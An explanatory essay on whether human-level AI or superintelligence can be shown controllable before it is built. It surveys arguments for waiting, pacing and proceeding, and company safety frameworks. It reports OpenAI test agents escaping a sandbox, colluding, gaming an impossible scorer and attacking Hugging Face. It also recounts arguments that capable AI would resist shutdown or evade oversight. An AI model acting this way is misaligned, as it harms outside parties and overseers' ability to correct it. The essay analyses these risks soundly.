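# Whether human-level AI can be shown to be safe before it is built

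## What the proposal says and what its terms mean

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators believe nobody should build artificial intelligence (AI) as capable as a human being until people know they can control it. Many leading AI companies openly aim to reach and pass that level, so the proposal would mean stopping work already under way.

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published a narrower version, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It now has 71,390 signatures. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon all signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and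 the public strongly supports it. Their ban would not cover AI that only matches people. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would also prevent the development of human-level AI, arguing that people would "lose (or cede) control to it".

The proposal raises a factual question and a practical one, which people often treat as the same. The factual question is whether anyone can know, before a system exists, that people will be able to control it. The practical question is what to do if nobody can know. Answering the first does not settle the second, because people who agree that such knowledge is impossible might still disagree about whether nobody should ever build the system or whether building it carefully is the only way to learn. The Future of Life Institute's second condition, public support, is separate from the question of knowledge, since a system could meet every safety standard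 and still lack that support.

### How developers build a model

Building an AI model takes several stages, so "before it is built" could refer to more than one point in time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages in order. Developers first collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other data. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and largest stage of its learning. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes an error, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task.

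Further training shapes the base model for use. Developers show it examples of good work, reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, alternating between training and tests until the results satisfy them. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access or filters for harmful content. The system may go first to the developer's own staff (internal use) and later to customers (release). Developers keep adjusting systems after release.

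A rule of "not before control is shown" could therefore apply at any of several points, and people would have different things to examine at each one.

| Where the rule applies | What people could examine at that point |
|---|---|
| Before pretraining | The plan, the data, the training code, and earlier or smaller models |
| Before further training | A base model whose behaviour is still rough |
| Before internal use | A trained model under test conditions |
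| Before release | A trained model, plus the developer's own experience of using it |

The first row differs from the rest because of how these systems acquire their behavior. Programmers write the instructions for ordinary software, whereas a model of this kind learns from data. Bengio and colleagues explain that even the patterns it uses to interpret an image or a sentence emerge during training. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, whose company makes ChatGPT, traced this approach to Alan Turing. According to Brockman, Turing argued in 1950 that nobody could write down all the rules for answering questions, and proposed building a "child machine" that a teacher could train with rewards and punishments.

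An engineer can check a bridge's drawings before construction because they fix the bridge's shape. Training code specifies how a model will learn but leaves open much of what it will learn. So before pretraining there is no finished system to inspect, and any evidence about its behaviour has to come from theory or from other models.

Recent practice mostly falls in the last row of the table. OpenAI slowed the release of its GPT-6 Astra model to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A month later the company abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). Both decisions concerned models that already existed. A check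 at that stage can come too late. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios notes that the models were still in testing when this happened.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Most of the field calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the term has no agreed meaning, and by late 2026 informed people disagreed about whether AGI already existed.

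OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that weekend that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted it and told Information Age that people would surely find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

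A high test score does not necessarily show that a model is human-level AI. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs a benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in which a player must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 7.78% on it, according to ARC Prize's published results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, where the model has to rely on notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved from one step to the next. In the second set-up it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the testers still declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), because their games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world mostly lacks. Astra's results on other tests are also uneven. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of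 AGI* (2026) lists 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

So the facts about Astra are fairly clear, and the quarrel is largely over what they amount to. The rival definitions measure different things:

- OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a claim about jobs.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and score ten mental abilities equally. On that scale GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, reached 57%, with a marked weakness in storing long-term memories.
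- ARC Prize looks for the ability to pick up any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
- Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that breadth is enough, and that AGI arrived when machines began to handle language, a view that Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or the efficiency of learning. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the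 individual verdicts may well have shifted since. The general point still holds that people can agree about what a system does and disagree about whether it is AGI.

Forecasts have the same problem. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score such predictions, compares three forecasting groups. The *State of AI Report*, an annual industry survey, predicted in October 2026 that AGI would come in 2027, but didn't define it. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters defined it strictly, as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. Their median date was 2050. The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, AI that can replace the human coders at an AI laboratory.

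This disagreement affects whether the proposal can still be carried out. If Brockman is right, it is too late to withhold human-level AI and the remaining choice is about the next systems, but there may be decades left if the expert panel is right. A rule would also require someone to predict which training run will reach human level, and the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between July and September suggests how hard that could be.

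Legal definitions can also change which systems count as superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill, apply the word to AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The Future of Life Institute uses it for systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill would therefore ban human-level AI, which a ban using the institute's definition would allow. On Brockman's view of Astra, the bill's definition would arguably include a product already on sale. It also includes any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, which might cover a base model that has had no further training. A separate part of the definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity,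 however narrow its other abilities.

### Control, alignment and verification

Control is people's lasting ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Making that ability last is the hardest part, because an off switch that works today may not work on a later version, or on a system that thousands of businesses depend on. Sanders and Casar list subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous capabilities whose removal a regulator should require. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than the company would like in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. This bears directly on control, because people have to notice a problem before they can correct it.

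Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. People often confuse it with human control over the system, but either can occur without the other. An AI system that manages an electricity grid as intended is aligned, but people have lost some control over it if the grid depends on it so heavily that switching it off would cause a blackout. A system that pursues the wrong goal but stops whenever an operator tells it to is poorly aligned, though still under human control.

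Verification means establishing, by proof, testing or structured argument, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, while testing covers only the cases someone tried. A structured argument, which engineers call a safety case, combines several kinds of evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. All three methods need a requirement precise enough to check, such as "the system halts within one second of a stop command." "The system is under control" is too vague to check, so anyone who wants control shown in advance must first specify what evidence would show it.

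### Two older ideas about unknown risks

The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. Governments adopted a mild form of it at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a conference of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, adopted a stronger form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Parents apply the strong form when they keep children off a frozen pond until somebody has drilled a hole and measured the ice. They lose little by waiting, because measuring is quick and nobody has to stand on the ice to do it. The proposal about AI also takes the strong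 form, but it is much less clear that anyone can measure the danger beforehand, and waiting may have serious drawbacks. Critics of the principle add that restrictions can also cause serious harm, for instance by delaying a medicine, and that the principle then seems to forbid the restriction too.

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are unknown and hardest to change once they are known. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). For example, a sink is easy to move on a kitchen plan, but the owners discover that it is in the wrong place only after months of cooking there, when moving it means breaking up the floor. With AI, the plan corresponds to the time before pretraining, and the finished kitchen to the time after release. Bengio and colleagues describe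 a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Advocates of a ban can use Collingridge's argument to point out how hard it is to undo a technology in wide use, and opponents can use it to point out how little anyone knows at the start.

### The three positions

Some people think nobody should build human-level AI, or at least superintelligence, until there is good evidence that people can control it. Others would develop control and capability together, at a pace that lets safety work keep up, because they think researchers can learn to control such systems only by working on real ones. A third group opposes waiting for proof. They argue that the proof may never come, and that waiting would do more harm than it prevents because people would lose the benefits of AI and less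 careful developers would gain ground.

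## The case for waiting until control is shown

The argument for waiting has two factual premises and a moral one:

1. If people lose control of a sufficiently capable AI system, they may never regain it.
2. The flaws that matter most may show only once the system exists and is capable enough to do serious damage.
3. Anyone who exposes other people to irreversible harm must first show that the risk is acceptably small.

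If all three hold, developers cannot count on repairing the system after they build it, so they must first show that they can control it, and must not build it if the evidence is inconclusive.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that the decisive flaws stay hidden until the system exists. If every serious flaw instead turned up first in a weaker system that people could still switch off, developers could find and fix problems as they went along, and the danger of an irreversible failure would be a reason to go carefully rather than to stop. But the more firmly people believe this premise, the harder it is for them to say what a developer could show beforehand, and their demand for evidence can turn into a permanent ban.

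Most people who make this argument worry mainly about superintelligence, so their case for stopping before human-level AI depends on how soon superintelligence would follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, expects a short gap. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human. Developers can also enlarge a system by adding chips, and a capable system could help improve its own design. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so progress elsewhere may well be slower. But if MIRI is right, a law that allowed human-level AI and banned only superintelligence would leave little time to act once human-level AI was built.

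### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out why an irreversible choice calls for more caution than a simple average of gains and losses suggests. Their example was the choice of whether to develop wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone can still develop it next year, but nobody can turn a developed site back into wilderness. If better information may arrive by next year, waiting has extra value because the owner can still act on it.

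The same arithmetic applies to an AI system. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people could control it, which would bring 100 units of benefit, and a 20% chance that they could not, which would do 300 units of harm. Waiting a few years reduces the benefit to 90 units because it arrives later. These figures are only illustrative.

| Choice | If people can control it (80%) | If they cannot (20%) | Average |
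|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Wait, learn the answer, build only if it is safe | +90 | 0 | +72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | +90 | −300 | +12 |
| Build now, when people can undo a mistake for 20 | +100 | −20 | +76 |

Building now has a positive average payoff, so a developer who considered only that would go ahead. Waiting is worth 52 more than building now, but only if the developer learns something from it. A developer who waits, learns nothing and builds anyway does worse than one who builds at once. If people could easily undo a mistake, building now would be the best choice, because they could learn by trying.

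Waiting can be better than building now even if it might not bring an answer. If it brings one with probability *p*, and the developer builds anyway if no answer comes, waiting is worth 12 + 60*p* on average. This is more than building now is worth if *p* is above about 13%.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. Someone who is 99% sure that people could control the system gets 96 for building now and 89.1 for waiting. For waiting to come out ahead, they would have to think the possible loss was much larger than 300. The calculation also assumes that people who wait can still build later. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, arguing that a pause would scare off investors and that the work would be hard to restart. With the figures in the table, building now becomes the better choice only if the chance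 of never restarting exceeds about 72%.

### One attempt and no retry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued for years that people will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky gives the fullest account of the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where he builds it on three failures from the last century.

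The first is Viking 1, a NASA lander that reached Mars in the 1970s. No technician could repair it there, so the engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction. Yudkowsky argues that a way of fixing mistakes can itself break, which applies equally to an off switch.

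NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics very well and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth could reproduce 11 months in space.

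Yudkowsky's last case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. Its builders had studied the previous war closely and judged that an army would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to cross the Ardennes forest. In 1940 the Germans crossed it faster than that, and France fell. France had only one chance at the war, even though its soldiers fought many battles.

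Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would combine all these difficulties. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then have to hope that what they learn still applies to systems that could. A system that reasons well may also know whether it is in a safe experiment or has real power. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten. MIRI's researchers add that a good theory might connect behaviour in training with behaviour in the world, but that fully testing it would require giving a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over.

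Other AI safety researchers think this undervalues practice on weaker systems. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page collected some of their replies, most of them to Yudkowsky's earlier writing. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith notes that people still learn from failures that do not end in extinction, and might catch a system trying to take over.

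Yudkowsky argues that people will not learn enough from weaker systems, though he does not deny that they can learn from them. Neither side has a measurement to settle this. Another commenter calls it a disagreement about quantity, which the essay does not specify. The Maginot Line is also weaker evidence than it first appears because, as a third commenter observes, Germany had only one attempt too, and its plan succeeded. Having a single attempt makes failure final but does not make it likely. Yudkowsky therefore needs separate arguments that alignment is extremely hard before he can conclude that disaster is nearly certain.

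The escape of OpenAI's models from their sandbox in July 2026 was the kind of early warning that Marks and Carlsmith expect, since the models misbehaved, people found out, and developers had a chance to respond. MIRI's researchers had also predicted such warnings, but they fear people will misread them. They argue that the first systems to attempt something dangerous tend to do it badly, so observers decide that the behaviour is no threat.

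### Bess's choice between constraint and autonomy

The historian Michael Bess gives a different argument for waiting in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. He imagines a robot with human-level intelligence and human-like motives. It looks for ways to improve itself, much as a person might take up exercise or go back to college, and rebuilds its body and software. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so the third round takes about half as long as the first. Within weeks it is unrecognisable and is remaking itself every few hours.

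Bess calls this "the paradox of autonomous intelligent agency". People would have designed the machine, yet it could completely escape their control. They would learn what it was like only by creating and dealing with it, and by then it might be too late.

Futurists have proposed several safeguards: a program that shuts the machine down, a moral code it cannot erase, or Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. Bess replies that these proposals all avoid the question of whether the machine is really autonomous. If the machine is not autonomous, the safeguards may work, but it is only a sophisticated automaton, far less capable than a person and therefore less useful. An autonomous machine will eventually get around them, because intelligence includes finding new ways to get what you want. It will bypass the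 shutdown program, rewrite its moral code and reinterpret the Three Laws to suit itself. People must therefore choose between machines they control and machines with an almost unlimited range of abilities. Citing the precautionary principle, Bess would put off autonomous machines indefinitely, until people are "completely certain" that they would do no harm.

This choice leaves out at least one possibility, that designers might build an autonomous machine that accepts correction. Bess goes from saying that an autonomous machine *could* get round its constraints to saying that it *would*. A bank manager could probably work out how to rob the vault, but most never try. The robot in the story outgrows its designers partly because they gave it human-like motives and made it value self-improvement.

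Unlike Bess, MIRI's researchers give a reason to doubt that option. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the machine off or changes its goal, so a capable machine would have grounds to resist both, even without a survival instinct. A machine whose goals include accepting correction could be an exception. The researchers think safer designs are possible in principle but do not expect anyone to find one soon.

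Autonomy also comes in degrees. MIRI's researchers describe one extreme, a superintelligence buried deep underground with no network connection or human contact, which would be harmless but useless. Systems that write code or suggest diagnoses while a person approves the important steps fall between that and complete freedom. People already find such systems very useful, though the sandbox escape showed that restrictions can fail. Bess is right that giving a machine more freedom tends to make it both more useful and harder to contain, but he treats autonomy as a choice between only two options.

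The constrained machines might also be worth more than Bess assumes. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder and now executive director of the Future of Life Institute, made this central to his case before the institute published its statement. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), he argued that people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without going far beyond the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4. He thought many of the benefits said to require more capable systems were themselves dangerous, while the risks from existing systems were serious but manageable. If he is right, the 10 units lost by delay in Arrow and Fisher's arithmetic would shrink towards zero.

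Developers have since gone well past the models of early 2024, and Aguirre has changed what he wants prohibited. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that governments must prohibit chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and must manage powerful general AI of the kind that already exists. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing in September 2026. Aguirre welcomed the calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), but wanted practical solutions to follow.

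### Suleyman's middle course

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, accepts much of the case for waiting, though he is also building advanced AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he asks how people could contain something whose purpose is to keep getting smarter than they are. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer". He adds that people would have to keep such a system contained forever, and that every company and government would have to take part.

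Suleyman proposes instead to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that far exceed people in particular fields, such as medicine, but have real limits on their autonomy. He is trying to escape Bess's choice by making a machine extremely useful while keeping it constrained. His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published medical cases, while human doctors managed about 20% at best. Those doctors had to work without colleagues or textbooks, so the comparison probably overstates the system's advantage.

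The results show that a system with one narrow job can be very valuable. They are weaker evidence that developers can do without general AI, because MAI-DxO directs general-purpose language models through the steps of a diagnosis. Suleyman also proposes an AI companion to help everyone with learning, work and the mental load of daily life, and this product does not clearly belong to a single field. He admits that developers of less safe systems might move faster than those who accept limits.

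Bess and MIRI want an answer before superintelligence is developed, while Suleyman, by his wording, wants "provable, robust containment and alignment" developed *alongside* it.

### Acting before the experts agree

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research nonprofit Resolution, previously worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and then was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses this rough figure to convey that several of the most basic disputes about AI are still open, and he doubts that anyone will settle them before it is too late to change course. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants a pause now.

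The companies plan to train models to have good character, use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and watch closely for deception. Irving thinks this combination could work, but he objects that the evidence for these methods comes from models whose work people can still mostly check, and the methods have to keep working once people no longer can.

Someone could accept all of this and still favour going ahead, because the dispute could be settled either way. Irving's argument for a pause therefore also depends on the first and third premises: extinction is permanent, a pause need not be, and so the people taking the risk should have to justify it. He need not share Yudkowsky's confidence that the attempt would fail.

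His argument also raises a problem for any rule that waits for experts to agree. If the main disputes stay open for the next ten years, a ban that lasts until scientists reach consensus will last at least that long.

### What would end the wait

Advocates of waiting differ considerably over what evidence they would accept. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants a formal proof. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) he argues that nobody has proved that people can control superintelligence, and that nobody should build it without such a proof. He also doubts that a proof is possible, partly because of impossibility theorems. Yudkowsky rejects this standard because he thinks nobody can prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, even in principle. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) he asked for "not perfect safety",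 only safety in the sense of not killing literally everyone, and thought even that could easily take 30 years to achieve.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills with that aim. Miotti also gives a reason not to leave the judgement to developers. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), which he wrote with Tolga Bilge, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for deciding whether its models were too dangerous. The news came shortly after the company said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one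 of them.

The table sets these standards beside the two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

| Advocate | What should wait | What would end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bess | Autonomous, human-level machines | Complete certainty that they would do no harm |
| Yampolskiy | Superintelligence | Proof that people can control it |
| MIRI | Superintelligence | At a minimum, scientific consensus that humanity would survive it |
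| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Aguirre (in 2024) | General AI well beyond GPT-4 | Perhaps nothing: "Not now, perhaps not ever" |
| Suleyman | Unlimited, highly autonomous superintelligence | Provable containment and alignment |

Complete certainty is impossible for any machine, and especially for Bess's, since he holds that people can learn what it is like only by creating it. His condition for building it can therefore never be met. Scientific consensus is easier to reach, because scientists can agree that a risk is small without proving that it is zero. But consensus depends on the scientists as well as the system, so they could agree and be wrong, or keep disagreeing about a system that is safe.

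The statement's signatories do not all read it the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it only requires adequate safety measures and is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is a much stricter requirement. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding or control, which suggests that no evidence could satisfy him. All three comments appear in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

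Other signatories include the retired admiral and former top US military officer Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and five Nobel laureates. About 5,000 of the signatures came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The list shows that the worry crosses political and religious lines, but it can't establish a scientific consensus, because anyone can sign and people who disagree are not on it.

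The institute commissioned a national US poll. In Hardin's wording, 64% wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence until there was "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", 73% supported "robust regulation", and 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". The 64% figure concerns when to develop superintelligence and the 5% figure concerns whether to leave AI development unregulated, though people often contrast the two. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count people with no opinion as opponents.

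The question's wording also makes waiting an easy answer, since few people would want a dangerous technology to go ahead before scientists agreed that it was safe. It leaves out how long the wait might be and what people might give up in the meantime. The statement sets no figure for "strong" public support, so even a much better poll could not establish whether its second condition had been met.

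## The case for developing control and capability together

Some people accept most of the case for waiting and still want to keep building, because they think safety research needs capable models to study. Nobody can test a method of catching deception, for example, until there is a model that can deceive.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has made this argument most prominently. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human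 psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

In Arrow and Fisher's analysis, waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. Amodei claims that they would have learned almost nothing by waiting in 2023 and would learn a lot now. That is a good reason to slow down, and an equally good reason to stop. If researchers can learn so much from today's models, they could study them for years without training anything more powerful.

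Amodei (2026) rejects a pause on other grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the comparison with bacteria. Today's models may be as poor a guide to superintelligence as the models of 2023 were to today's models. The natural reply is to increase capability in small steps and study each generation before building the next, which is roughly what the leading companies say they do.

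### Thresholds and safeguards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish rules for handling severe risks from their models. Four more joined later, and twelve had published their rules by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Most of these frameworks use "if-then" rules. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon, and decides what safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then tests each new model, and if a model has the ability, the safeguards must be in place before the company goes further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that a company unable to meet the required standard should commit to pausing development or release until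 it can.

Tests of Claude Opus 4 did not establish whether it could give serious help to someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4. It therefore released the model in May 2025 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, including filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

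Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself here, as advocates of waiting want developers to do, but on a smaller scale. Under their rule, doubt would stop a developer from building the model at all. Anthropic had already built Opus 4, and doubt only led it to release the model with more safeguards. The threshold also concerned misuse of the model, which is a different problem from losing control of it. Anthropic itself wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the result.

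Independent raters have given the frameworks low scores. Stelling and her co-authors, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 51%.

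The gaps matter especially for control. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had ready. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken its word. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written down, so the scores could be too low for a company that does more than it promises and too high for one that does less.

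A second group of raters looked at conduct as well as documents. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. According to the institute's summary, grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F, and no company did better than D+ on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. Stuart Russell, one of the graders, had signed the institute's statement on superintelligence, so the panel was not neutral about the stakes. But SaferAI's raters, who used a different method, also found the frameworks weak.

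The panel's most damaging finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Staged development can substitute for waiting only if a company will stop when its safeguards fall short. Otherwise, reaching a threshold requires the company to add safeguards but never to pause.

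### What happened at Hugging Face

A month after the panel stopped gathering evidence, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spend six days at the company investigating. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

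OpenAI had been running a test of hacking skill on tens of thousands of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had mistakenly made some of the tasks impossible, and many of these agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

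Before the investigation, people believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigation gave a fuller account, but the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

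The incident supports Amodei's claim that researchers can learn more from capable models. In 2023 nobody could have watched hundreds of agents organise an attack, but researchers now have over a thousand records of how one happened. The incident also shows that learning this way can cause harm, because the lesson came by accident and the victim was another company. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

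Amodei drew a similar conclusion. The attack did little damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, which it reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

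### Slowing down without stopping

Anthropic had been moving towards supporting a slowdown before the attack. In June 2026 it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September Amodei wanted development to slow down. Besides the attack, he was worried that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

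He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three parts:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
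- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are complying.

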